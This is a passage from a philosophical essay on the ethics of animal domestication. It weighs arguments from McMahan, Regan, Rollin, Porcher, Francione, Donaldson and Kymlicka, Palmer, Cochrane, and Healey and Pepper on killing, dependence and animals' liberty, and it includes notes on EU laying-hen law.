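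McMahan is uneasy, however, because the same scheme seems clearly wrong for humans. If people were engineered to die at fifty with healthy organs, and some freely agreed to donate them, it would be hard to say that anyone had violated their rights, since they would have good lives and could not have had longer ones. He suggests that the wrong may lie in creating short-lived people when we could have created longer-lived ones, or in creating a group who are our equals but have worse prospects, but neither explanation satisfies him. He adds that if the early death came from a natural mutation, we would try to eliminate the gene in humans but might welcome it in a farm animal. He does not know whether we should trust that difference in our reactions.

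The case separates an objection to killing from an objection to short lives. The view that slaughter is wrong because it goes against a living animal's interests gives no reason to object to the engineered herd. Anyone who finds the herd just as disturbing must object to something else, such as designing an animal's body around our appetites. That is an objection to breeding, and it might also apply to existing farm animals bred for meat or eggs. The case also shows that raising animals for meat does not strictly require killing them, although no farmer can yet avoid it. According to Heikkinen, McMahan later said in an interview that he still did not know whether eating meat was wrong.

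### Regan and the right not to be killed

On all these calculations, a large enough benefit could justify killing the pig. Tom Regan thought this was the basic mistake. In *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), he complained that utilitarians treat animals as receptacles that matter only for the pleasure they contain. Singer uses the word himself, though he warns against taking it literally, since pleasure cannot exist apart from a being who feels it. Regan held that all subjects of a life have equal value in their own right. Killing one because others will gain treats it as a mere resource. Buying another pig cannot put this right, because the farmer has wronged the pig he killed.

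Regan's objection would rule out the killing however few years the pig had left and however heavily we discounted them, even by 99%. That is its great advantage over McMahan's, which would fail if the pig's interest were weak enough or there were enough diners.

The best reply is that nearly everyone, including most ethical vegetarians, would accept killing an animal in some cases where equal rights would forbid it. McMahan asks us to suppose that surgeons could save two five-year-old children by painlessly killing a chimpanzee and using its organs. Most people would allow this, but almost nobody would allow the surgeons to kill a third child for the same purpose. If both reactions are sound, a chimpanzee does not have the same right to life as a child, and a pig probably doesn't either.

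Regan's followers can reject the reaction to the chimpanzee. McMahan admits that self-interest and bad religious arguments have made our intuitions about animals very unreliable. Another option is to give animals a weaker right, which would forbid killing a pig for a sandwich but not killing a chimpanzee to save two children. In 2008, McMahan thought this hardly made sense, because a right of a given kind normally has the same strength in everyone who has it. But by 2025 he was defending moral constraints against harming and killing that vary in strength with an individual's psychological capacities. He still thinks animals with very simple minds are replaceable. Yet if constraints can vary in strength, a modest one against killing pigs for pleasure no longer looks odd, and it would be enough to condemn most slaughter in countries where people have plenty else to eat.

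### Farms that kill and keepers who do not

Some defenders of humane farming want farmers to respect their animals as individuals and also to regard them as replaceable. R. M. Hare and the philosopher Gary Varner supported this with a two-level theory, on which people follow simple moral rules in daily life and leave utilitarian calculation for reflection. Delon argues that the two attitudes cannot be kept apart. A farmer who really respects a particular hen will find it hard to think that any other hen could replace her, and if he does think so, it is unclear what his respect amounts to.

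Even if the killing is wrong, the people who buy the meat may have a defence. Heikkinen discusses one from Abelard Podgorski, who accepts for the sake of argument that animals have the same moral status as humans and that death harms them. A shopper who buys pork does nothing to the pig it came from, which is already dead. Her money leads farmers to breed more pigs, and she has no way to bring those pigs into existence without their later being slaughtered. If their lives are worth living, he argues, they have no complaint against her, though they do have one against the farmer, who could breed them and then let them live.

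Heikkinen rejects the defence, partly because it relies on the same non-identity reasoning that would excuse a breeder for choosing weak-legged chickens. He also shows that Podgorski's own reasoning has the strange result that buying milk is worse than buying meat. A dairy cow first calves at about two and usually gives milk until she is between four and six, so continued demand can lead a farmer to impregnate a cow who already exists, and buying milk then harms her. The defence doesn't help our hen's keeper anyway, since he does the killing himself.

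If the keeper decides not to kill the hen, McMahan's argument implies that he owes her care for as long as she needs it, because he bred a dependent animal for his own purposes. He must therefore budget for several years of feed and vet's bills after her last egg, though he may still ask the vet to end her life if she has only pain ahead of her. Few commercial farms could afford this, but a household with six hens can. None of the arguments against killing would apply to a household that did this, although people would still decide which hens exist, where they live, and when they are shut in at night.

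## The case for good husbandry as a fair exchange

Many farmers think they owe a hen something while she is laying, though few think they owe her years of care after she stops. They would describe this as an exchange in which she gets food, shelter and protection, and they get eggs and eventually meat. In one respect this is a better defence of farming than the larder argument, because it relies on what the farmer does for the hen once she exists. When he shuts out the fox or treats her for mites, she is plainly better off than if he had not.

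### Rollin and the broken bargain

Bernard Rollin (2011), in *Animal Rights as a Mainstream Phenomenon*, calls traditional farming roughly "a fair contract between humans and animals". Farmers put their animals in surroundings that suited them, then added what nature often failed to supply, such as food in a famine or help with a difficult birth. Rollin uses Aristotle's word *telos* for the animal nature that a good farmer respects, such as "the pigness of the pig". A pig's telos includes moving about on soft soil, so keeping a pregnant sow in a crate where she can't move about violates it, even if she is well fed.

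Rollin thinks the contract lasted because farmers did well only if their animals did. A nineteenth-century farmer who caged 100,000 hens in one building would have lost them all to disease within a month. After the Second World War, antibiotics, vaccines and ventilation removed that check, and animals could now suffer in ways that did not reduce output. Rollin attributes the change to officials and scientists who remembered the hunger of the Depression, saw people leaving the land, and wanted cheap and plentiful food. He doesn't think they were cruel, but he holds that humans still broke the contract.

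Rollin's best evidence that some farmers took the bargain seriously comes from Colorado, where one year many calves fell ill with scours, a severe diarrhoea. He talked to half a dozen ranchers, and every one had spent more on treatment than the calves were worth. One called it "part of my bargain with the animal". By contrast, the company running a large indoor pig unit required a worker to kill the sick pigs he found with a blow to the head. He instead came in on his own time and cured them with his own medicine. The company fired him, and reduced the penalty to a reprimand only when he proved that he had paid for everything himself.

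These are a few stories from Rollin's acquaintances, and they are hard to reconcile with his other explanation. If, as he also claims, self-interest "virtually assured good treatment", then for most of history nobody had much reason to break the contract. VIN's *Straining the Bond*, an article on a veterinary website, concedes that once people could profitably break it, they did so "with surprising ease". Self-interest also never protected animals from harms that cost the farmer nothing. Farmers castrated calves without anaesthetic for centuries, and the calves still grew into oxen that pulled ploughs well.

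As a remedy, Rollin proposes laws that would require farms to respect each animal's telos but still let farmers use and kill animals. He accepts that animals are property and so, strictly, cannot have legal rights. But he thinks the law can give them the same protection by limiting what owners may do, just as it bars car owners from driving on the pavement.

### Porcher's partners in work

The French sociologist Jocelyne Porcher, who used to keep sheep, thinks welfare is the wrong thing to ask for. She points out in *Animal welfare and society* (2022) that people do not go to work mainly to feel well. They want a job that makes sense, the means to do it properly, and some recognition. She thinks farm animals are partners in work and that farmers owe them respect on similar grounds. A dairy cow knows the rules of the milking parlour, the rhythm of the machine and the farmer's voice, and at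 pasture she returns to a world of grass and other cows. Good working conditions have to make sense in both worlds. Porcher asks about rest, training and retirement for cows and for pet dogs, because keeping someone company all day is work too.

Porcher describes the relationship between farmers and their animals as an exchange of gifts, in the sense of the anthropologist Marcel Mauss, who held that a gift creates a duty to accept it and to give something back. Farmers give constant care, and the animals give milk, wool and sometimes their lives. Industrial farming, she argues, broke this cycle by treating animals as things. She still considers slaughter part of husbandry, because a farm has limited room and feed, so some animals must leave if new ones are born. She wants farmers to control the killing, for example by doing it on the farm, and notes that many keep a few retired animals with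 the herd.

The same journal invited Gary Francione to respond. In his part of *Animal welfare and society*, Francione (2022) objects that a labour relationship holds between persons, whereas a cow is the property of her supposed colleague. Dairy farmers repeatedly make her pregnant, take each calf away, and usually send her to slaughter after about six years. Francione has seen the separation deeply distress both cow and calf. He adds that some slaveholders also spoke of respect and of a shared, productive relationship.

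In her published response, Porcher accuses Francione of using the concept of property to conceal work, and so of missing the difference between husbandry and industry. She also finds it condescending to think of cows as if they were people. She reports that when a farmer slaughters a pig in a meadow among its herd, the others notice that it has stopped moving and go back to what they were doing. Even an animal shelter has limited room, so it can keep taking new arrivals only if others leave.

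The pigs' calm is a good reason to prefer killing them in the meadow to killing them in a slaughterhouse, but we can learn little from it about what a dead pig lost, since an animal can lose good years without knowing it. The argument from limited room is weaker still, because a farmer could breed fewer animals and a shelter can stop taking them in when it is full. A dairy farmer has less choice, because a cow must calve to give milk, but then milk production depends on producing calves for whom there is no room.

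If farm animals are workers, as Porcher argues, we may owe them more than she concludes. We owe old human workers a pension, and nobody would kill them to make room for younger ones. A pig's life also isn't a gift, because a giver must be able to refuse and the pig has no say in whether it is killed.

### Whether any animal agreed

In *The Covenant of the Wild: Why Animals Chose Domestication* (1992), the science writer Stephen Budiansky argues that animals chose domestication, at least at the start. *The Idea of the Domesticated Animal Contract* (Palmer, 1997) explains his argument that wild animals came to human settlements for food and safety, and over time lost the fears and defences they no longer needed. On this view, domestication was a "product of nature" and benefited the animals. Aurochs, the wild ancestors of cattle, are extinct, and Science News' *'Domesticated' explores how humans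 have altered animals* adds that wild goats, sheep, camels and wolves have all dwindled. For Budiansky, humans break the contract only if they leave animals worse sheltered or protected than they would have been in the wild.

The archaeology gives him some support, since junglefowl and the ancestors of dogs probably did approach people uninvited. Francione answers him in *Is the Domestication of Animals Morally Justifiable?*, an essay on his website, The Abolitionist Approach. A wolf who hung around a camp still lived as a wolf and could leave whenever she liked, so by staying she didn't agree that her descendants should become pugs. Some dogs do have easier lives than wolves, but this doesn't show that any wolf would have given up her way of life for theirs. And the story about wolves doesn't apply to many of the other species people domesticated.

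Palmer tests the contract more systematically. She finds that theories of the social contract, which justify government by an agreement among the governed, nearly all have four features. The parties move from one condition to another, they give up some freedom, they consent as free equals who understand the terms, and they all gain. Domestication clearly has the first two features but lacks the third, because no animal understood the terms.

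Some theorists claim only tacit consent, meaning that accepting the benefits of an arrangement counts as agreeing to it. Palmer replies that the contract then depends on Budiansky's version of history, which is one of several. Even a real agreement among the first wolves would not explain why dogs today are bound by it, just as a treaty among our remote ancestors would not explain why we must obey a government.

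Later generations of animals also could not leave the arrangement. Thomas Hobbes, whose theory gives the ruler almost unlimited power, still allowed a subject to resist a ruler who tried to kill him. But most domesticated animals could not go back to the wild however badly people treated them, because breeding has changed their bodies and habits. Palmer concludes that talk of consent is as meaningless here as claiming that a person agrees to be human by being born.

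Breeding creates a further problem, because keepers have bred from the more docile animals for many generations. Suppose a landlord could breed tenants who never complained about the rent. Their silence would be no evidence that the rent was fair. Breeding has not removed every preference, though, and our hen still wants her patch of dry earth. So when a cow walks calmly to the milking parlour, that is some evidence that she doesn't mind being milked, but not that she has authorized it.

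On the fourth feature, Budiansky counts the gains to species, while contracts are normally meant to benefit the individuals who make them. Palmer imagines invaders from space who breed vast numbers of humans for fatness, docility and large babies. Nobody would say that humanity had done well out of this just because there were more of us. She also observes that a pet gives up its freedom for lifelong protection, while a farmed animal is protected only until slaughter.

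Palmer objects to the word "contract" because it suggests an agreement nobody made, and so makes human power over animals look more legitimate than it may be. She does not argue that domestication is wrong.

### The contract as a test of fairness

A defender of husbandry can drop the claim that animals agreed and use the contract only as a test of fairness. The philosopher Jan Narveson suggested that animals might give hypothetical consent, meaning they would accept domestication if they could understand it. Palmer thinks this fails too, because the animals have no alternative. But the lack of an alternative doesn't seem to rule out the test. A baby can neither understand her guardian nor leave him, yet we can sensibly ask whether a trustee acting for her would accept how the guardian spends her money, and we can ask the same kind of question about a hen and her keeper.

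It is hard to decide what the trustee should compare the keeper's terms with. If the alternative is life in the wild, nearly any terms will be acceptable, since most farmed hens would soon die there. The English philosopher Roger Scruton relied on this comparison in a pamphlet that The Independent quotes, where he claimed that human unkindness has a "moderation and control" that nature lacks. But people helped to make the wild so dangerous by hunting the aurochs and taking its land, and it would be odd to count shelter from that danger as a favour to cattle. If the alternative is never having existed, we return to the larder argument.

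The fairest comparison is with other terms the keeper could offer. The trustee would let the keeper lock the hen in at night and probably take her eggs, since the hen gets a great deal in return for them. The trustee would reject a battery cage, and would also reject slaughter, since the keeper could go on feeding the hen instead. The exchange justifies taking a hen's eggs much more easily than killing her, unless she has very little interest in living on.

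### Holding keepers to their side

Hens cannot enforce even fair terms, so someone has to do it for them. In *A Political Philosophy*, Scruton (2006) gives this job to shoppers. He argues that people who care about animals have a duty to eat meat ("Duty requires us, therefore, to eat our friends"). If only indifferent people bought meat, he reasons, kind farmers would have no customers, and vegetarians would have no economic influence over how other farmers treated their animals. Conscientious carnivores who pay more for better meat give farmers a reason to change. Scruton also wants to "remoralize" eating by replacing the solitary burger with meals like the Sunday roast, where a family gives thanks and shares its food with guests.

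Scruton is right that a farmer who raises pigs outdoors needs someone to buy the pork. But this supports a duty to buy it only if killing the pigs is permissible, and enjoying the meal does not show that it is. Vegetarians also have more influence than he acknowledged. They reduce the number of caged hens by not buying their eggs, and they can campaign for better laws.

European Union law on laying hens shows what such laws can achieve. In his opening essay for the exchange with Porcher, Francione explains that the EU banned the conventional battery cage after a twelve-year transition but still permits "enriched" cages, which add features such as a nest and a perch. He notes that even very conservative welfare groups see little improvement in them. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that enriched cages held about 135.2 million hens in 2025,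 or 34.5% of the EU flock.

It also describes a leaked draft law, which the European Commission expected to present formally on 9 December 2026 and could still change. The draft would end cages and stop hatcheries from routinely killing day-old male chicks, of whom they now kill about 330 million a year. Most hatcheries would instead identify the males inside the egg.

| | EU law in November 2026 | Reported changes in the draft |
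|---|---|---|
| Breeding | Breeders may select hens for high output | None |
| Custody | No battery cages, but enriched cages allowed | No cages, after up to 12 years for existing farms |
| Use | Farms may take and sell the eggs | None |
| Killing | Hatcheries may kill male chicks, and farms may send hens to slaughter | No routine killing of male chicks after five years, or ten for hatcheries that export chicks |

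Progress has been slow. Nearly 1.4 million Europeans signed a petition against cages, and in 2021 the Commission promised to propose a ban by the end of 2023. It missed the deadline, and campaigners sued. On 25 November 2026 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission must give a new timetable, though Adevărul's *Adio, cuști pentru porci, găini și iepuri* (2026) stresses that the judges neither imposed a ban nor set a date for one. The Commission had made its promise to the citizens behind the petition, and the hens themselves had been promised nothing that a court could enforce.

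Rollin's standard would require more than the draft does, because a crowded barn without cages can still leave a hen nowhere to dust-bathe. But a farm could meet his standard and still send her to slaughter when she stopped laying. The Commission estimates that its reforms would raise the price of eggs by about 0.53%, and keeping every hen until she died of old age would cost far more.

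## The abolitionist argument from property and permanent dependence

The draft European law would end cages but still let farmers send healthy hens to slaughter. Gary Francione thinks we should expect results like this as long as animals are property. His theory, developed partly with Anna Charlton, contains two arguments against domestication, one about ownership and one about permanent dependence. Only the second could show that domestication is inherently unjust, because it would still apply if nobody owned animals.

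### What owners may do

Francione holds that all humans have a moral right, independent of law, not to be treated purely as a resource. Slavery violated this right even when slaves were well fed, because a slaveholder could treat a slave's life and most basic interests as worthless. In *Abolitionist Animal Rights/Abolitionist Veganism*, the Abolitionist Approach's summary of his theory, he extends the right to every sentient being. He argues that we could deny it to animals only by declaring that they have no moral value at all, which few people believe. If he is right, people must give up milk, eggs and wool as well as meat.

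In *Animal Rights and Domesticated Nonhumans*, a 2007 essay for the Abolitionist Approach, Francione compares a dog with a car. The law protects an owner's decision to treat his dog as one of the family, just as it protects his decision to change his car's oil every thousand miles. It also protects him if he chains the dog in the yard as a guard dog and gives her minimal food and no affection. Some campaigners want owners to call themselves "guardians", but Francione thinks the word changes nothing as long as a guardian can still take a healthy dog to the vet to be killed.

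Francione doesn't expect regulation to do much better. Protecting animals costs money, and he argues that people generally pay only when they get something back. A reform might make housing more expensive but cut vets' bills, so that farms become more efficient. Where a reform does raise costs, it rarely raises them enough to drive customers away. Europe's proposed reforms fit this pattern well because they would barely change the price of eggs. He also thinks that reforms make people more comfortable about using animals, so he refuses to campaign for them. He criticizes Peter Singer for leading a 2005 effort to praise an American supermarket chain for its labels on humanely produced meat. But he gives no figures showing that such labels increase demand, and a caged hen has a strong interest in getting out of its cage even if the reform makes shoppers more comfortable.

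Rollin would reply that the law can limit owners as strictly as we like, even against their financial interests. The owner of a protected historic house, for example, may not demolish it to build flats, however profitable that would be. Francione can answer that equally strict rules for hens would close most egg farms, and that voters who buy eggs are unlikely to support them. This is politically plausible, but it doesn't show that owned animals could never have strong protection. If the law did forbid owners to kill, neglect or sell healthy animals, an owner would have little more power than a guardian, and it would hardly matter whether we called the animals property.

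Even if the property argument succeeds, it shows only that owning animals is wrong. Parents have custody of their children without owning them, and our hen's keeper could look after her on similar terms. Francione needs his other argument, the one from permanent dependence, to justify a ban on breeding.

### Dependence without ownership

In an essay on his website, The Abolitionist Approach, Francione says it would be unacceptable to breed more dogs even if legislators abolished the ownership of dogs. Under such a law, people who lived with a dog would have to treat her much like a child. They could not use her to guard the house or win prizes, and they could end her life only if she were, say, incurably ill and in great pain.

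Francione objects to domestication for two main reasons. The first is that domesticated animals depend on people for life. People control whether a dog eats and drinks, when she sleeps and relieves herself, and how much exercise she gets. A small child is just as dependent but normally grows up, whereas a dog remains in what Francione calls a "netherworld of vulnerability", belonging neither to the wild nor fully to human society. The second reason is that people made dogs this way on purpose, breeding them to be submissive because submissive animals are easier to use. Francione concludes that it is wrong to create such beings. He thinks domestication is wrong however well people treat the animals, because kind treatment doesn't change their dependence or the reason for it. He says he would not let the last two dogs on earth breed, even if all their descendants were certain of loving homes.

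Francione still thinks we should look after the domesticated animals already here. In *Pets*, Francione (2012) asks readers to adopt or foster if they can: "Domestication is morally wrong but they are here now and they need our care." He and his partner live with five rescued dogs, whom he describes as refugees. One is blind and deaf because breeders mate grey-coated Shetland sheepdogs to get mostly white puppies, which sell for more. When philosophers ask whether we should save a child or a dog from a burning house, Francione answers that we create such conflicts by breeding dogs and should stop breeding them.

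His account of dependence seems too sweeping. An ownerless street dog decides for herself when to sleep, while a dog in a flat has to wait for her walk because somebody has shut the door. A dog flap and a garden would make the dog in the flat less dependent without changing her genes. In *Animals and the Frontiers of Citizenship*, Kymlicka and Donaldson (2014) note that many domesticated animals have escaped to form feral populations. They expect that most horses would choose to spend less time with people and more with other horses if they could.

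So an animal's dependence comes partly from her body and partly from how people keep her, and better keeping can reduce only the second. Bodily dependence varies greatly. A pug who struggles to breathe may need a vet all her life, while a hardy pony might need little more than land. Francione could reply that even street dogs need people, but he would then have to explain why needing people is bad.

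### Whether the argument insults dependent people

Donaldson and Kymlicka think Francione has no good explanation. In *Zoopolis* they call his view "morally perverse", because if dependence made a life undignified, many disabled people would lead undignified lives. In a 2014 interview, which NonZeroSum reposted as *Between the Species; An Interview with Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka*, they argue that everyone depends on others to some degree and at some stages of life, and that the indignity arises only when others respond with mockery, abuse or neglect. They also object to describing domesticated animals as stunted versions of their wild ancestors. Dogs have evolved to pay close attention to people and want their company. If that makes dogs less dignified than solitary tigers, humans must be less dignified than tigers too, because they also need company.

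In a passage quoted in This Cage Is Worms' *Sunaura Taylor on Disability and Animals* (2013), the disability scholar Sunaura Taylor applies the same thought to farm animals. She rejects both exploiting them because they depend on us and letting them die out as the vegan alternative. She asks instead whether humans and animals could recognize that they depend on each other.

Francione agrees that disregarding the dignity of disabled people would be wrong but denies that his argument does so. Societies spend a great deal on preventing disabling injuries and on helping disabled people live as independently as they wish, and they can do this without valuing dependent people any less. This seems right, because people can think a condition is worth preventing and still respect everyone who has it. A surgeon who repairs a damaged spine, for example, does not insult patients who use wheelchairs.

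Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) even accept part of his premise, that people should not have made animals so dependent. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, they argue that dependence is not demeaning in itself, but that it is wrong "to induce dependency", as people have done through domestication and selective breeding. They also think it is wrong to treat individuals as dependent in matters they can manage for themselves. They favour sanctuaries where domesticated animals can learn to rely less on humans for food and protection from predators.

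But this concession isn't enough to justify Francione's ban on breeding. Inducing dependency normally means taking away independence that someone had or would have had. People do this to an elephant when they capture her, and early keepers arguably did it to whole lineages over many generations. Someone who mates two spaniels takes no independence from the puppies, who could not have existed as wolves. Mating them might still be wrong, as breeding the weak-legged chickens was, but the complaint there was that the breeder should have chosen a sturdier strain. Similarly, the complaint against a pug breeder is that he should breed healthier and more capable dogs. Francione has to show that nobody should breed even the most capable dog, and he can't easily say that her life would be too bad to be worth starting, because he admits that people make some of these animals happy "in one sense".

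Francione also argues that human dependence comes with safeguards. A disabled person belongs to a society that has decided to protect its vulnerable members, and she has enforceable rights if her carers harm her. Animals mostly lack such safeguards now. But in Francione's thought experiment the law has changed, and officials could inspect a dog's home as they inspect a care home. Some profoundly disabled people can't report abuse either, so other people have to watch over them and speak for them.

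LSE's *Pets and power* (2025) offers a more careful version of his concern. Vulnerability is part of every life, but we can criticize social arrangements that create it or make it worse, especially where one party can give or withhold at will what the other needs. This objection is to the keeper's power, so it would apply much less to an ownerless dog fed by a whole village.

Francione's point about submission is harder to answer, because dogs bred for docility, like the landlord's uncomplaining tenants, would show few signs of objecting even if people treated them badly. But breeders don't have to select for docility. The hen's keeper could breed from birds that forage well and peck strangers, and he would still be controlling the breeding of a domesticated population. The objection is strong against most breeding as people have practised it, but it does not show that all domestication is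 inherently unjust.

### Whether emancipation is a model

Donaldson and Kymlicka base their other objection on a comparison with the end of slavery. They argue that humans brought animals into society as a caste whose hereditary role is to serve others, and so owe them the membership that justice required for freed people. In the interview, they call extinction an evasion of justice. They say that "nuking the planet" would suffice if the only goal were to end domination.

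The 2014 article gives the example of Bill and Lou, a pair of oxen who ploughed the fields at Green Mountain College in Vermont for ten years. When Lou injured his leg, Bill would not work with another ox. The college decided to kill them and serve them as hamburgers in its cafeteria. A nearby sanctuary had offered to take them for free, but the college refused, arguing that retired oxen would go on eating and producing greenhouse gases without doing any work.

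Francione, like Donaldson and Kymlicka, would have sent Bill and Lou to the sanctuary. But he thinks that the college should never have had oxen and that nobody should breed any more oxen, while Donaldson and Kymlicka think that oxen could work on fair terms, with health care and retirement, if the work suited them.

He replies that the comparison with slavery fails. A slave who is no longer legally property can run her own life, though she may face great difficulty in a hostile society, while a dog who is no longer property still needs someone to feed her. He says the change from wolf to dog is nothing like the change from African to African American. He finds it ironic that writers who accuse him of prejudice against disabled people make a comparison he considers arguably racist. He says his own comparison concerns only the law, which made both slaves and animals property. Yet his theory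 takes its name from the movement against slavery, and *Afro Dog*, which discusses him, observes that such comparisons have mainly served animal rights, regardless of their impact on African Americans and Afro-Caribbean people.

Francione is right that freeing a dog would not be enough, but Donaldson and Kymlicka also want society to give her lifelong care. If her need for care is a reason why no more dogs should exist, that is because of the argument from dependence, and the reply about slavery adds nothing to it. Francione also asks what sense it makes to perpetuate a moral mistake. But people can continue something that began as a wrong without repeating the wrong, as a couple do when they raise a family in a city whose founders took the land by force.

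The comparison doesn't establish a duty to keep breeding animals either. Francione accepts that people must care for the animals already alive. The history of emancipation doesn't settle whether people should breed more, because freed people decided for themselves whether to have children.

### Humans made to be companions

Francione also challenges anyone who thinks breeding dogs is acceptable. Scientists may soon be able to create humans with various mental and physical traits. Suppose that, to provide people with company or help with a few household jobs, they created humans who would always be dependent and had no families to care about them. Francione guesses that most of us would reject this absolutely. He argues that if we still allow people to breed permanently dependent animals as companions, we are guilty of speciesism, which means giving an individual's interests less weight merely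 because of its species.

The example combines several features, any of which might explain why it seems so wrong. A different case helps show how much permanent dependence matters. A couple know that any child of theirs will have a severe intellectual disability and need care for life. They want a child to love, so they have one and arrange good care for her after their deaths. Some people would have advised them against it, but few would say they had treated their daughter unjustly. By contrast, Kavka's couple, who had a child in order to sell her to a slaveholder, did wrong even if she grew up able to look after herself. Creating someone to serve others therefore seems to explain more of our reaction than creating someone who will always be dependent.

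In a harder version of the case, the people do no housework. A firm designs them to have roughly the mental abilities of a dog and an affectionate, obedient temperament. It sells them only to loving homes, where they have full legal protection and their one task is to keep their buyers company. Most of us would still be appalled, and a defender of pet breeding has to explain how this differs from selling a puppy.

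She might say that the firm's catalogue would degrade disabled people who already exist, which is a good reason to close the firm but doesn't concern the people it makes. She might instead say that the firm could have created humans with ordinary abilities. But those would have been different people, so the firm's creations could not make this complaint on their own behalf. McMahan faced a similar difficulty with the people engineered to die at fifty, and he did not know whether to trust his feeling that the human case was worse. Anyone who thinks that species makes no moral difference in itself should probably conclude that the firm and the puppy breeder do the same kind of wrong by creating someone with a character chosen to please the buyer.

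That conclusion would condemn much of the pet trade and nearly all farm breeding, but not necessarily every birth of a domesticated animal. Francione directs the test at Donaldson and Kymlicka, and describes the animals as "citizens" whom we create to serve us. Donaldson and Kymlicka think that animals might contribute something, as sheep do when they graze around solar panels, but only if the work suits the animals' own interests and inclinations. Suppose two dogs in a household have puppies, and nobody has chosen the parents for their temperament or plans to sell the litter. Their owners are much more like the couple with the disabled daughter than like the firm. They would still have to decide how many puppies they could look after and where the puppies would live, and Francione's test cannot settle whether that much control would wrong the animals.

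## Whether animals have an interest in controlling their own lives

A puppy's owners decide where she sleeps, what she eats and when she goes out. If she has an interest in making these decisions herself, even kind owners deprive her of something by making them for her. Otherwise, they wrong her only when they make her suffer or cut her life short.

### Cochrane on plans of life

Cochrane (2009), a theorist of the political turn, argues in *Do animals have an interest in liberty?* that most animals have no interest in liberty for its own sake. He distinguishes an intrinsic interest in liberty from an instrumental one. A hen in a cramped cage has an instrumental interest in getting out, because the cage makes her suffer, and this interest can be very strong. She would have an intrinsic interest only if freedom made her life better regardless of what else it brought her.

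Cochrane thinks most humans do have an intrinsic interest in liberty. In one of his examples, the film *The Truman Show*, Truman Burbank has a pleasant life with a loving wife and good friends, but they are all actors and his life is a television programme. Cochrane also describes a slave whose master has brought her up to want nothing more than to serve him. Both are content, yet most of us think they would be better off free. Cochrane explains this by saying that both are autonomous, meaning that they can form a view of what a good life would be for them, revise it and act on it. Other people have denied them the chance to do so.

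This kind of autonomy requires thinking about one's own desires as well as having them, and Cochrane finds little evidence that fish, frogs, rats or cats can do this. He therefore thinks that breeding and training a child to be a gymnast would harm her by forcing a way of life on her, while breeding and training a horse for show-jumping would not necessarily harm it. Great apes, whales and dolphins may be exceptions. The evidence about them is unclear, so he thinks that, as a precaution, states should forbid people to keep or use them.

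Tom Regan proposed a less demanding kind of autonomy, which an animal has if she has preferences and can act to satisfy them. Cochrane accepts that many animals have it but denies that it gives them an interest in liberty itself. A well-treated pet dog can pursue food, comfort, exercise and company even though his owner controls his life, whereas a contented slave cannot choose her own way of life. Cochrane also rejects the argument that animals need freedom in order to live naturally. A stag who fights over mates may be a better example of a stag, but if he loses he may be terribly injured, and having behaved as stags do does not make his life any better for him.

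If Cochrane is right, keeping animals is not wrong in itself. In "Born in Chains? The Ethics of Animal Domestication" (2014, quoted in Healey and Pepper), he denies that animals have "an intrinsic interest in having ultimate control over their own lives". But he is stricter than most welfarists. In *Animal rights without liberation*, he gives sentient animals a right not to be killed as well as a right not to be made to suffer. He would forbid our hen's keeper to kill her when she stops laying, but would not object in principle to the fence.

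The comparison between the dog and the slave has a weakness. The slave's contentment counts for little because her master produced it, but breeders and trainers produce a dog's wish to please in much the same way, and Cochrane doesn't think this harms the dog. He can reply that the master suppressed plans the slave would otherwise have made, whereas a dog has no such plans to suppress. That answer is consistent, but it applies equally to a human who will never be able to form a plan of life.

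Cochrane accepts this implication. He points out that people rightly make decisions for infants and severely disabled adults, and that it would be absurd to say that putting a baby in a nappy violates her interests. Such humans still have interests in avoiding suffering and staying alive, and he adds that ordinarily nobody may use them against the wishes of their parents or guardians. But that rule does little to protect them from a guardian who wants to use them. Suppose a man is the guardian of his severely disabled sister, hires her out as a film extra and keeps her fee. She doesn't mind the work and has everything she needs. Many people will think he wrongs her, and Cochrane's theory can't easily explain why.

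### Choosing without a plan

Healey and Pepper hold that people's power over an animal is legitimate only if the animal has no unanswered moral complaint against it. They make three complaints on behalf of pets: that people hold this power for their own purposes, that it prevents pets from running their own lives, and that it exposes pets to serious, avoidable harm. Only the second complaint directly contradicts Cochrane.

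The power in question is directive power, the power to control how another individual acts. An owner exercises it by force when she pulls on a dog's lead, and by training when she teaches a puppy not to bark. Officials exercise it when they ban dogs from children's play areas, even though the dogs don't know the rule exists.

Healey and Pepper argue that animals can have an interest in controlling their lives without being able to plan them, because plans explain only part of why control matters to humans. Adults have a right to decide whether to eat a third chocolate bar, even though the choice may well be bad and has little to do with their plan of life. Drawing on the philosopher Seana Shiffrin, Healey and Pepper argue that it is fitting for each of us to have some control over our experiences because nobody else can live through them for us. They think the same is true of any subject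 of a life, so a dog whose owner yanks him along by the neck loses control over his experiences as well as comfort. Wilcox (2021), in *The Intrinsic Value of Liberty for Non-Human Animals*, likewise argues that liberty is good for animals even when it doesn't improve their lives as they experience them.

A woman with advanced dementia may be unable to plan but still like to choose her own cardigan. If her carer always chose it for her, most of us would think she had lost something. Cochrane could answer that we think so because she would be annoyed. If she didn't mind at all, it would be less clear that she had lost much. Similarly, a dog's lead seems to matter most when the dog is straining against it. Healey and Pepper make a good case that control can matter to someone who has no plan of life, but it is harder to say how much it matters to someone who doesn't miss it.

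In an earlier paper, *Interspecies Justice*, Pepper and Healey argue that an animal has a right to decide a matter if she has a strong enough interest in deciding it and is competent to do so. In one of their examples, a man called Dan offers a stray cat, Hubert, shelter during the Canadian winter. Hubert usually comes in but sometimes prefers to sit in the snow. Dan must leave him there, despite the cars and the risk of frostbite, because Hubert understands the choice. But when a deadly virus spreads among the local cats, Dan may catch Hubert and have him vaccinated against his will, because nobody can explain a vaccine to him.

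Pepper and Healey don't think animals can consent, since consenting means knowingly waiving a right. But an animal can show that she accepts something, as a rat does when she climbs onto an open hand. Her acceptance counts only if it is voluntary and she understands what she is accepting. People also need stronger evidence of acceptance before riding an animal than before stroking one. Pepper and Healey say that acceptance under threat of deprivation doesn't count, yet they count it when a dog puts up with a bath to avoid being banished to the kitchen.

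In that paper, Healey and Pepper rejected the abolitionist conclusion as unnecessary, but by 2025 they were defending abolition for pets. The two positions are partly compatible, since Dan neither bred Hubert nor locks him in, and they still allow such relationships. But the earlier paper also describes a woman who lives with a dog and respects his wishes by watching whether he fetches his ball or climbs into the car. Healey and Pepper now think people should stop creating animals for such households, even when the owner is this attentive.

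### What experiments could settle

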